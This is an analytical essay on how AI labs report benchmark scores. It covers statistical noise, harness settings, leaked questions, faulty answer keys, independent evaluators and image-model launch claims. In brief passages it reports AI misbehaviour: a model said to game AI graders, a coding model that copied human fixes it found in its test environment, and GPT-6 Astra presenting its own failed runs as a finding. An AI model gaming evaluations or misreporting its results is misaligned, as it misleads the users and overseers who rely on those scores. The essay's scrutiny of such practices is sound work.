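When a task has no answer key, the score depends on the grader. In ARC-AGI-3 the game counts the actions, but many tests of professional work use an automatic judge, a model that scores the output. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. If so, its scores from automatic judges overstate its usefulness. Readers can at least discount those scores if a footnote names the judge.

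Finally, the developer may have copied its rivals' scores or tested their models itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Chan notes that OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, while the other models' scores came from tests without such prompts. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Anthropic was clearer about its rivals' settings when it reported results on the robotics test RoboDojo in November 2026. It compared Fable 5.2 with other frontier models "run on the same harness" and with specialized robot-control systems.

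Rerunning tests on a rival's model can also cause problems. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a weaker fallback model had answered them. On the programming test ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

### How much of a lead is chance

Even with identical settings, a model would get a somewhat different score if it took the test again, or if the test contained other questions of the same kind. For questions that are either right or wrong, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

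standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. If a model gets 87% on a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13/198) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true value plausibly lies, extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 82% to 92%.

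Now suppose a rival gets 89%. Its 2-point lead is four questions. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is √(2.4² + 2.2²), or 3.3 points. That is larger than the lead. Two equally good models would be at least 2 points apart in more than half of such comparisons. Being reasonably confident in a lead of this size would take about 2,000 questions.

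Chance affects scores less on larger tests, so settings matter more by comparison. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, which puts the standard error of an 87% score below 0.3 points. GPT-4o gained 1.5 points from step-by-step prompting, far more than chance would explain.

The two models answer the same 198 questions, but the earlier calculation treats them as if they had taken separate tests. A tester can instead compare them question by question and set aside those that both got right or both got wrong. Suppose the models differ on only 12 questions, with the leader right on 8 and the rival on 4. The standard error of the lead falls from 3.3 to 1.7 points. The lead is still unconvincing, since 12 coin tosses split 8 to 4 or more unevenly 39% of the time. Even if the models differed on just four questions and the leader won all four, one model or the other would win all four by chance one time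 in eight. Outsiders can't make this comparison from launch tables, which contain only totals, so they need the developer to publish the result for each question.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the variation from rerunning the same test. If the model that scored 87% always answered 79% of the questions correctly, always got 5% wrong, and had an even chance on the other 16%, the standard error from this variation would be 1.4 points for one run and 0.5 for the average of eight. But the standard error for how the model would do on other questions of the same kind would fall only from 2.4 points to 2.0, because rerunning a test adds no new questions.

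This run-to-run noise also inflates a score when a company picks the best of several. In the example above, if six effort settings were equally good, the best score from one run at each would be 1.8 points too high on average. According to The Next Web, OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points.

The formula does not apply directly to ARC-AGI-3, where a model can get partial credit and the levels within a game resemble each other. The number of games matters most, and the public set has only 25. If the hidden set has 50 games and a model's scores on individual games have a standard deviation of 40 points, each model's average would have a standard error of 5.7 points. Fable's 8.7-point lead on the standard harness would then be only slightly more than one standard error of the difference, and Astra's 2.3-point lead with the adapters could come from little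 more than one failed game. The harness changes each model's score by much more than either lead, so its effect is better supported than the ranking of the two models.

### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

Adding more questions and runs doesn't help if the model has seen the answers. The questions may be in its training data, it may find them on the web, or the test environment may contain the solutions. The last of these happened with IQuest-Coder, a fairly small programming model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The Decoder reports that a developer found that the test environment included later versions of the software, in which human programmers had already fixed the bugs, and that the model had looked up their fixes.

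The number of points a leak adds is harder to measure. The usual method is to write new questions and see how far the score falls. OpenAI did this with its own version of ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 61 points lower than on the public one. That drop is an upper limit on the effect of leaks, because the new flaws may also be harder to exploit.

Faulty tests usually push scores down. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, and a model that scores 99% has probably seen the key. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* used an AI agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found major problems in 25.7% of them, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. The problems included wrong answers, ambiguous instructions, environments that lacked required software, and grading programs that rejected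 correct solutions. Removing the faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified raised average performance by 9.9% and changed the ranking of models.

The auditing agent makes mistakes too. It found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had separately fixed. Some of its warnings were wrong when the researchers reviewed them by hand. The 25.7% is therefore a rough figure, and part of the rise on SWE-bench Verified may come from removing tasks that were difficult but not faulty. OpenAI has nevertheless stopped using SWE-bench Verified internally, and gave as examples two tasks with unreliable grading, both of which the agent had flagged.

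### What a footnote must state

Someone who wants to repeat a test needs at least the following from its footnote:

- the exact version of the model, its reasoning effort, and any fallback model that answered in its place
- the version of the benchmark, which part of it the developer used, how many tasks that includes, and how it counted unfinished ones
- the harness and prompts, preferably as published code, with the tools, web access and limits on text, time or cost
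- the number of attempts per task, the rule for combining them, and the number of complete runs
- who or what graded the answers
- for every rival's score, who measured it and which of these settings were different

A reader also needs the number of tasks to calculate a standard error, but developers sometimes leave it out. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked up OpenAI's internal test for made-up answers in the GPT-6 Astra system card and found that it "doesn't even include the number of test items", according to The Next Web.

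A short footnote could give the settings behind GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%: "ARC-AGI-3, hidden games, high effort, Provider Adapter harness, run by ARC Prize for $18,817. Best score on the Standard harness: 62.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is from the Standard harness." If the footnote also gave the number of games and runs and linked to the testing code, which ARC Prize already publishes, anyone with access to the hidden games could repeat the test.

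## Independent tests of language and image-understanding models

An outside evaluator can check a launch score by running the same test. The evaluator usually pays for API access like any other customer. It then chooses settings, runs the test with them on every model, and compares each result with the developer's number.

According to its documentation, Epoch AI tests models on GPQA Diamond by asking them to reason step by step, without giving them worked examples. It leaves the temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) at the API's default, runs most models 16 times, and averages the scores. It also publishes its code and the full transcripts, with a barrier against bots to keep the questions out of training data.

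Even this simple procedure measures more than science knowledge. The scoring program gives points only for answers in a fixed format, such as "Answer: B". Three older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, because their answers often didn't use this format.

Using the same settings for every model can also put some models at a disadvantage. Epoch AI notes in a newsletter post that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its Responses API instead of the older Chat Completions API. The developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, where a model deals with simulated users. According to its documentation, Epoch AI uses Chat Completions for OpenAI models, so some of its scores for them may be slightly low.

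Testing a model soon after its release makes errors more likely. Artificial Analysis aims to test leading models within 24 hours of release, according to its *Access the world's leading insights on AI*. But Epoch AI found that companies hosting openly available models made more mistakes with a new model than with established ones, and that such bugs tend to get fixed over time. An early score below the developer's may therefore reflect the host's mistakes. This is less of a problem for closed models, which developers usually host themselves.

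### Who runs the tests, and who pays

| Evaluator | Main source of money | Access it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Donations, plus contracts with AI companies and others | Mostly public APIs |
| Artificial Analysis | Customers who pay for its data | APIs, as soon as possible after release |
| Arena | Sales of rankings and analytics to AI developers | Models from developers, including unreleased ones |
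| ARC Prize | Donations to a nonprofit foundation | Early access, for scores on launch day |
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | Agreements with developers for early access |

Epoch AI gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, which gave about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations since 2022 for which Epoch AI lists amounts. Epoch AI also does contract work for companies whose models it tests. It lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small project for Anthropic in 2024. It invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

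Epoch AI's work for OpenAI has been controversial. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and The Decoder describes that funding as secret. Epoch AI now lists the project publicly and promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. The first score in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra is on FrontierMath. Readers should know about the funding, though it doesn't make the score wrong.

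Arena depends more heavily on AI developers, which supply it with unreleased models and buy the data from its users' judgments. About five million people a month judge model outputs for free, partly because Arena lets them try those unreleased models. Asplund estimates in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that Arena's revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million in 2025.

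Evaluators in this position have a reason to avoid offending developers, but some publish unwelcome results anyway. Epoch AI had two OpenAI projects in 2026, and that November it published a test on which OpenAI's newest model did much worse than Anthropic's.

Governments contribute testing software as well as results. Epoch AI runs its tests on Inspect, the UK government's open-source evaluation software. Sharing software makes results easier to compare and repeat, but a bug in it could affect several evaluators' results.

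Cost limits who can do this work. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites one project that spent $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks. It also cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking frontier models grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

### Do published scores hold up?

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own measurements for eight models, the latest from 2025. It chose the best model it had tested from each developer.

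| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Gap | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

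No gap is larger than one standard error. Epoch AI calculated that chance would produce a gap at least as large as either of the two largest about a third of the time, and the smaller gaps more often. It concludes that systematic overstatement is rare.

I would put it more narrowly: the comparison rules out large exaggerations on this test.

The standard error is 2.6 points, so Google would have had to publish a score of about 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro for the gap to be statistically significant.

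The comparison is also more lenient than it looks. Epoch AI's standard errors mostly reflect the choice of questions, but the developers used the same questions, so only the variation between runs matters here. If a single run has a standard error of 1.4 points, and Meta ran the test once and Epoch AI 16 times, Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 2.8 points is about two standard errors, which is borderline.

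Developers' GPQA scores may also be slightly high. Mistral hadn't published one for its model, so Epoch AI used a score from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers did publish are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points in the developers' favor. Seven coin tosses give six or more heads one time in 16, so this could be chance. Developers could also have used favorable settings or published a good run.

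The comparison covers only one model per developer, so it leaves out at least one known mismatch. Anthropic published 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, while Epoch AI got 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the difference to test settings but couldn't identify which, because developers often don't report them. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues mention a similar case from 2023, when Google reported 71.8% on MMLU for a Gemini model and outside researchers got 65.2%, a gap too large to be due to chance on a test of MMLU's size.

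GPQA Diamond is also easy to reproduce because each question has four fixed options and needs no tools. On programming tests, the harness can change a score by more than 10 points, so developers' and independent testers' scores are less likely to agree closely unless both use the same harness.

Repeating the comparison on 2026 models would reveal little, since Epoch AI now considers GPQA saturated. More recent outside evidence is mostly about how models rank. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. Artificial Analysis also found Fable ahead on coding agents, the result that OpenAI left blank in its launch table.

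These index numbers can change even when the model doesn't. Fable 5.1 scores 164 in Lee's article and 166 in the October 23 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The newsletter also reports on Epoch AI's reviews of eight benchmarks. Epoch AI graded one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. Rerunning a flawed benchmark can confirm a score but doesn't make it more meaningful.

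### Scores on real work

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its employees' jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

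Hong and colleagues consider 65% a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of that work. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on text so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The average does leave out one success, a basic chart-making task that Epoch AI had dropped because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

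*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the next versions in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Again, no model met the standard for employees.

Some of the 17 points may be due to chance. If the gap between the models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 7.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32 points. A real gap would not be surprising, though, because most benchmarks consist of clearly defined tasks that a program can grade, and in October the models did worst on open-ended tasks that required judgment.

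Another outside test produced the opposite ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, but finds it weak at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, whereas Epoch AI used the work of one research organization. The more useful test for a buyer is the one closer to the work the model will do.

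The scoring rule also affects results. The Remote Labor Index counts a freelance project as automated only if human judges rate the model's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out, but the newer models also had better agent software, which may account for part of the rise.

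A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still rarely complete the task. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 65%, it does so about 1% of the time.

### Image understanding

MMMU ranked second among benchmarks for Western developers in 2025. Its roughly 11,500 questions come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, and include images such as charts, diagrams, chemical structures and sheet music. Most questions are multiple choice, and answering them requires both image understanding and subject knowledge.

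A model can answer some questions of this kind without the image, because the wording reveals the answer or general knowledge is enough to work it out. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model can answer 30 of them from the text alone. Without the images, it would get those 30 right and guess about 17 of the other 70 correctly, for a score of about 47%. If it scored 80% with the images, it would have answered 50 of the 70 questions that need them, or 71%. Testers can measure this effect by rerunning the test without the images, and they can publish both scores.

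MMMU-Pro, a 2024 successor, addresses the problem by removing questions that text-only models could answer, raising the number of options to as many as ten, and adding a version in which the question itself appears inside the image. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU and 51.9% on MMMU-Pro. Part of that drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. If GPT-4o answered 59% of the questions correctly without guessing and picked at random on the rest, going from four options to ten would by itself lower its score from about 69% to 63%.

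In recent launches, AI companies also test vision through computer use. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* calls computer use Astra's clearest technical win, citing OpenAI's comparison with Claude Opus 5, which scored 70.2%. That 2.4-point lead is small, since even on a test with 400 tasks the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. ScreenSpot-Pro isolates the visual skill better, because a failed OSWorld task doesn't show whether the model misread the screen or made a bad plan.

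GardenBench is an outside test of more everyday vision. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, funded by Canadian research councils, ran it on 16 models in the second half of August 2026. Seven of its 11 groups of tasks use images. Models identify birds and the outlines of countries, read a transit map, and answer questions about photographs of a bookshelf and a wardrobe. They get one attempt, without tools, and must match the expected answer exactly.

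GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average among the models that can read images, at 73%, and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. They averaged 87% and 90% on the four text groups, which implies about 65% and 62% on the seven image groups. This fits the impression in Epoch AI's newsletter that visual and spatial reasoning lags behind reasoning about text. The weakness is uneven, since models did very well on birds but averaged below 15% on both the bookshelf and the wardrobe. Some of those failures may be due to strict matching, which counts a correct answer in the wrong form as wrong.

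The order of the top models changed from day to day, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may improve and degrade after release. Chance is a simpler explanation for most of these changes, because with about 100 tests, a one-point lead means one more correct answer. The paper also gives the number of tests as 105 in one place and 102 in another, while its list of task groups adds up to 107.

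### What outsiders cannot supply

Only the developer can search a model's training data for test questions. Epoch AI warns that its own results, especially on an older mathematics benchmark, may be too high because models may have trained on the questions. Keeping the questions secret, as Cummins-Mburu and colleagues do, reduces this risk.

Outsiders also can't test a model without access to it. Epoch AI has no results of its own for PaLM and Gopher, two older Google models, because it couldn't run them. Lack of access matters most for research on how much AI speeds up AI development, since developers can use new models internally before they release them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation nonprofit METR, uses tests of public models to study this subject.

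A released model can also change. In a trial of GardenBench in late July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and on July 29 OpenAI reported that it had changed the model. Someone who reruns a launch test months later may be testing a different version, and can't test the original unless the developer keeps it available.

Finally, outsiders can't find out how many benchmarks, settings and runs the developer tried before it chose which results to publish.

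## What image-generator launches report and omit

Outsiders can check a launch score only if the developer publishes one, and image-generator companies differ widely in whether they do. In 2026, Google published tables of ratings with its image models, OpenAI mostly published figures on speed and use, and Microsoft cited its rank on an outside leaderboard.

Many of these models have two names. Google's Nano Banana 2 is formally Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and Nano Banana Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Image. OpenAI calls its image product ChatGPT Images and the models behind it GPT-Image, so Images 2.0 and GPT-Image-2 are the same release. The table lists the main numbers from seven launches in 2026.

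| Kind of number | Launch | What the developer reported | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Google, Nano Banana 2 (February) | Nine rows of preference ratings | Model card |
| Quality | OpenAI, GPT-Image-2 (April) | First on Arena, 242 points ahead | Developer post |
| Quality | Google, Nano Banana 2 Lite (June) | Thirteen rows of preference ratings | Model card |
| Quality | Microsoft, MAI-Image-2.6 (August) | Second on Arena, 79 points above its predecessor | Company statements |
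| Quality | Alibaba, Qwen-Image 2.1 (September) | Better than Nano Banana 2 on internal benchmarks | Company statements |
| Speed | OpenAI, Images 2.5 (September) | Up to 50% less waiting | Launch post |
| Speed | OpenAI, Images 2.6 (November) | As little as six seconds per image | Launch post |
| Usage | Google, Nano Banana 2 (February) | 20 million uses of a tool that detects AI images | Launch post |
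| Usage | OpenAI, Images 2.6 (November) | 4 billion images a week | Launch post |
| Safety | OpenAI, Images 2.5 (September) | Unsafe images from 1.09% and 1.41% of test prompts | System card |

### OpenAI: speed and use

OpenAI's September launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), presents a "state-of-the-art image model" with sharper details, more natural lighting and more precise editing, but gives no score for any of these. The evidence is sample pictures, videos of successive edits, and three quotations from customers. In one, the head of product at Higgsfield AI praises how well the model "understands what not to change".

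Some of these claims would be easy to measure. For example, OpenAI writes that the model is better at editing only what the user asked for. A tester could make 500 edits with both the new model and the previous one, and count the edits in which something else changed too. OpenAI probably has such figures, since it needs some way of knowing that the new model is better, but it left them out of the post.

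OpenAI's post does give a figure for speed, a cut of up to 50% in latency (the wait for an image) compared with Images 2.0. That is the best case, so the cut for a typical image may be much smaller. For Flare, the faster of the two new models in the API, the post gives the figure as 50%, without "up to". In the same sentence, OpenAI also promises higher-quality images than GPT-Image-2 but gives no number for quality.

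OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) followed in November and opens with the same kinds of numbers. The new version generates images "50% faster than before", which could mean half the wait or 50% more images per minute. An image that took 20 seconds with Images 2.5 would take 10 seconds on the first reading and about 13 on the second.

OpenAI also gives one absolute time, saying that Flare can produce an image in as little as six seconds when quality is set to low. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* lists five fixed quality settings for the previous Flare, from low to max. If the new version has similar settings, the six-second figure applies to the least demanding one, and a buyer would need to know how much worse the images are at that setting to use the figure.

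OpenAI reported weekly use of more than 3 billion images in September and 4 billion in November. That suggests growth of up to a third in eight weeks, but OpenAI said the November count includes Codex, its programming tool, and didn't say whether the September count does. Usage is also weak evidence of quality. ChatGPT includes the image model, so the count could be high even if a rival made better pictures.

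The longer documents give numbers for safety. The introduction to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes better editing and more accurate infographics in words, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) introduces that model's gains the same way. The first table in the 2.5 card covers prompts designed to produce forbidden images. It shows how often an unsafe picture got through, to two decimal places, for both new models and for Images 2.0.

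In April, OpenAI did cite a third party's quality number. *Introducing gpt-image-2*, a post for developers, reports that the model took first place on every Image Arena leaderboard within hours of launch, with a 242-point lead in text-to-image (making a picture from a written request). The post doesn't give the number of votes or a confidence interval, which matter for a result only hours old.

### Google's rating tables

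Google publishes much more about quality, but mostly in model cards rather than launch posts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) has 16 rows of preference ratings, each for a different kind of task. Human raters compared images from Google's new model, its predecessor and three models from other companies. The new model came first in all 16. These are six of the rows:

| Task | Gemini 3 Pro Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT-Image 1 |
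|---|---|---|---|
| Editing several characters | 1213 ± 16 | 950 ± 10 | 997 ± 13 |
| Infographics | 1268 ± 17 | 1162 ± 11 | 1087 ± 12 |
| General text-to-image | 1094 ± 16 | 1037 ± 8 | 1025 ± 9 |
| Text rendering | 1198 ± 18 | 997 ± 10 | 1150 ± 14 |
| Stylization | 1098 ± 11 | 933 ± 7 | 1069 ± 9 |
| Visual design | 1104 ± 16 | 1083 ± 7 | 1028 ± 11 |

Google led in every test, as a reader would expect when a company chooses its own tests, but the size of its leads varies in a believable way. It was more than 200 points ahead of OpenAI at editing several characters and only 29 ahead at stylization (redoing a picture in another style).

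The next card is more surprising. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) came out in February with nine rows. OpenAI had released GPT-Image 1.5 in the meantime, and Google included it:

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, thinking and search on | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Gemini 3 Pro Image | GPT-Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 1079 ± 7 | 1073 ± 5 | 1021 ± 5 | 1047 ± 5 |
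| Visual quality | 1140 ± 6 | 1129 ± 6 | 1043 ± 5 | 975 ± 5 |
| Infographics | 1114 ± 14 | 1074 ± 12 | 1102 ± 13 | 985 ± 12 |
| General editing | 1065 ± 9 | 1047 ± 9 | 1051 ± 10 | 995 ± 8 |
| Character editing | 1056 ± 7 | 1049 ± 7 | 1050 ± 8 | 1025 ± 7 |
| Creative editing | 1023 ± 7 | 1031 ± 7 | 1004 ± 7 | 1017 ± 7 |
| Object and background editing | 1029 ± 8 | 1018 ± 8 | 1042 ± 10 | 976 ± 8 |
| Several input images | 1037 ± 8 | 1016 ± 8 | 1056 ± 12 | 1014 ± 9 |
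| Stylization | 1045 ± 7 | 1031 ± 7 | 1045 ± 9 | 996 ± 7 |

OpenAI's model scored 1047 on overall preference, and Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1021. Three months earlier, Google had reported the Pro model 69 points ahead of GPT-Image 1 on general text-to-image. Google was still selling Pro in February, so publishing the new result made one of its current products look worse than a competitor's. It had a reason to publish the result anyway, since the model it was launching scored higher than both.

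The new model's results also depend on its settings. With thinking and web search turned on, it leads six rows, ties Pro in one and trails Pro in two. Without them, it leads only three rows and trails Pro in the other six, though twice by four points or less. Fortin and Alessio (2026) say in *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* that programmers get the minimal level of thinking unless they change the settings. The results without thinking and search are therefore probably closer to what many of them see.

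An outside result from the same period supports Google's numbers. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reports that Nano Banana 2 was 32 points ahead of GPT-Image 1.5 on Arena. In Google's own test, it led by 26 points without search and 32 with it. The two tests used different raters and prompts, so such close agreement is partly luck, but it would be unlikely if Google had heavily favored its own model.

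### What the tables leave out

Google's cards don't give the number of prompts or raters, the instructions to the raters, or an explanation of the plus-or-minus figures. Each omission limits what a reader can conclude.

The plus-or-minus figures could be standard errors or 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as wide. In November, Gemini 3 Pro Image led its predecessor in visual design by 21 points, 1104 ± 16 to 1083 ± 7. If the figures are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is √(16² + 7²), or about 17 points, and two equally good models would differ by at least 21 points nearly one time in four, so the improvement is doubtful. If they are 95% intervals, that would happen only about one time in 50, and the improvement is fairly convincing. Pro's 26-point deficit to GPT-Image 1.5 in February is large enough to be convincing in either case.

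A reader can only roughly estimate the number of comparisons from the ± figure. On the usual Elo scale, a rating from n comparisons between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 347/√n. A margin of ±16 would therefore mean about 470 comparisons if it is a standard error, or about 1,800 if it is a 95% interval. A margin of ±5, typical of the overall-preference row in February, would mean about 4,800 or 18,500.

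Even an exact count of comparisons would not be enough without the number of prompts. Twenty raters judging 50 prompts and one rater judging 1,000 prompts both produce 1,000 comparisons. The first design measures opinion on those 50 prompts quite precisely but is a much poorer guide to how the model handles other prompts. Google's plus-or-minus figures may or may not account for the number of prompts.

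The instructions matter because raters can prefer a picture for different reasons. In the February card, GPT-Image 1.5 is 26 points above Gemini 3 Pro Image on overall preference but 68 points below it on visual quality. Raters may have thought OpenAI's pictures looked worse but followed the prompts better, or the instructions for "visual quality" may have directed their attention to something like sharpness, which few people care about when they choose freely. The difference would matter to a company making posters.

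The card also doesn't specify whether people or a model judged the infographics. Google lists both human comparisons and an automatic judge for factuality among its methods, and the infographics row is labeled "Factuality".

Google says it tested text rendering, visual design, editing from rough drawings, and editing over several turns for the February card, but neither table has a row for any of them. Google also lists GenExam, a public benchmark in which models draw answers to exam-style questions, and describes how experts rated the pictures, but the card has no GenExam score.

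The missing text-rendering score is the most important of these gaps, because Google advertised that ability. Fortin and Alessio promise developers "crisp and accurate" text, but the card lists small text, long paragraphs and full pages among the model's weaknesses. Text rendering was also one of the two categories in which OpenAI came closest to Google in November, trailing by 48 points. Google might have left out a disappointing new score or cut the row to keep the tables short, and the card doesn't rule out either explanation.

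Ratings from one model card can't fill the gaps in another. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1094 for general text-to-image in November and 1021 for overall preference in February, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image fell from 1037 to 942. Ratings depend on which models are in the pool, so the drops don't necessarily mean that either model got worse. But the gap between them grew from 57 points to 79, so the prompts, raters or settings had probably changed too.

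### A table its own model does not win

In June, Google released a cheaper model, Nano Banana 2 Lite. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) lists its ratings on 13 tasks, with and without thinking, alongside those of eight other models. The new model does not come first on any task. An OpenAI model, listed as "GPT 2 Response API Low", leads on 11 tasks. Tencent's Hunyuan v3 leads in stylization, and Gemini 3 Pro Image leads in editing several characters.

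The OpenAI model is almost certainly GPT-Image-2 at its low quality setting. Google may have chosen that setting because it was launching a cheap model and wanted to compare models at a similar price, but GPT-Image-2 would probably have won by more at a higher setting. Some of its 11 wins are also too small to be strong evidence that it is better. It leads Pro by five points in character editing and by ten in object editing, with plus-or-minus figures of 6 to 14.

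The quality setting may explain part of a large gap between Google's results and Arena's. In Google's June table, GPT-Image-2 leads Nano Banana 2 by 42 points in general text-to-image, which on the usual scale means raters preferred it about 56% of the time. In April, Arena's voters had put it 242 points ahead of the same Google model, or about 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. That score came from the first 12 hours of voting. The prompts and voters also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the 200-point gap comes from the setting. A citation of either lead should name the test and, where possible, the setting.

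The June card discloses more about rivals than about some of Google's own tests. It mentions evaluations of text in different languages, factuality and editing over several turns, but reports no results for any of them. It does specify the measure for the editing test, a win rate from side-by-side human comparisons.

The lists of known weaknesses are of little help to a buyer comparing models. All three Google cards list the same six in the same words, from blurry small text to confusion between left and right. Yet in the June table, the Lite model's rating for editing text is almost 150 points below Nano Banana 2's.

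The cards give ratings for quality but no comparable safety results. Google describes who tested the models, which kinds of content its policies forbid, and which safeguards it used, but doesn't report how often forbidden images got past them. It also argues that the Flash and Flash-Lite image models are unlikely to reach its thresholds for dangerous capabilities because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more general model, did not reach them. By contrast, OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 gives percentages for safety and describes the gains in quality in words.

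### Specifications in place of scores

Google's consumer posts give a very different impression from the cards. The consumer post *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026) reports no quality score. Most of its numbers are specifications: the model can keep up to five characters and 14 objects consistent and make images from 512 pixels to 4K. The post for developers does include a graphic of text-to-image benchmarks.

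"Up to 14 objects" is a limit and doesn't tell readers how often the model succeeds. If the model reproduced each object faithfully 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 14 would come out right in only 49% of images (0.95¹⁴). The February card's only row for multiple inputs covers one to three images. The June card has a row for up to 14 products, in which Nano Banana 2 scores 1084, against 1098 for Pro and 1122 for OpenAI's model. These scores show that raters preferred some rivals' results, but not how often any model got all 14 products right.

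Raisinghani also recommends Nano Banana Pro for work that needs "maximum factual accuracy". In the February ratings for infographics, Pro scored 1102 ± 13 and Nano Banana 2 with search scored 1114 ± 14, so Pro shows no advantage there. A customer making infographics could reasonably start with Nano Banana 2, which is faster, and turn search on.

Google launched Nano Banana 3 on December 8, 2026. *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (Alessio and Segaran, 2026) calls it Google's "most precise image model" and promises consistent characters and edits that last over several turns. An overnight test in the Chinese press, 凤凰网's *连夜实测Nano Banana 3* (2026), adds details from Google's documentation. The model is built on Gemini 3.6 Flash, generates images at 1K and 2K, enlarges them to 4K and 8K, and can split a picture into three to six layers. Image output costs $30 per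 million tokens, the same as before.

The tester at 凤凰网 compared several of Google's pictures with ones from ChatGPT Images 2.6 and preferred OpenAI's for texture, composition and lighting. The tester found Google's somewhat dirty and plastic but was impressed by the editing tools. One edit turned a photograph of a Chinese chess game into a view from above. The new angle was right, but some of the writing was garbled and one of the generals, the equivalent of a king, had disappeared.

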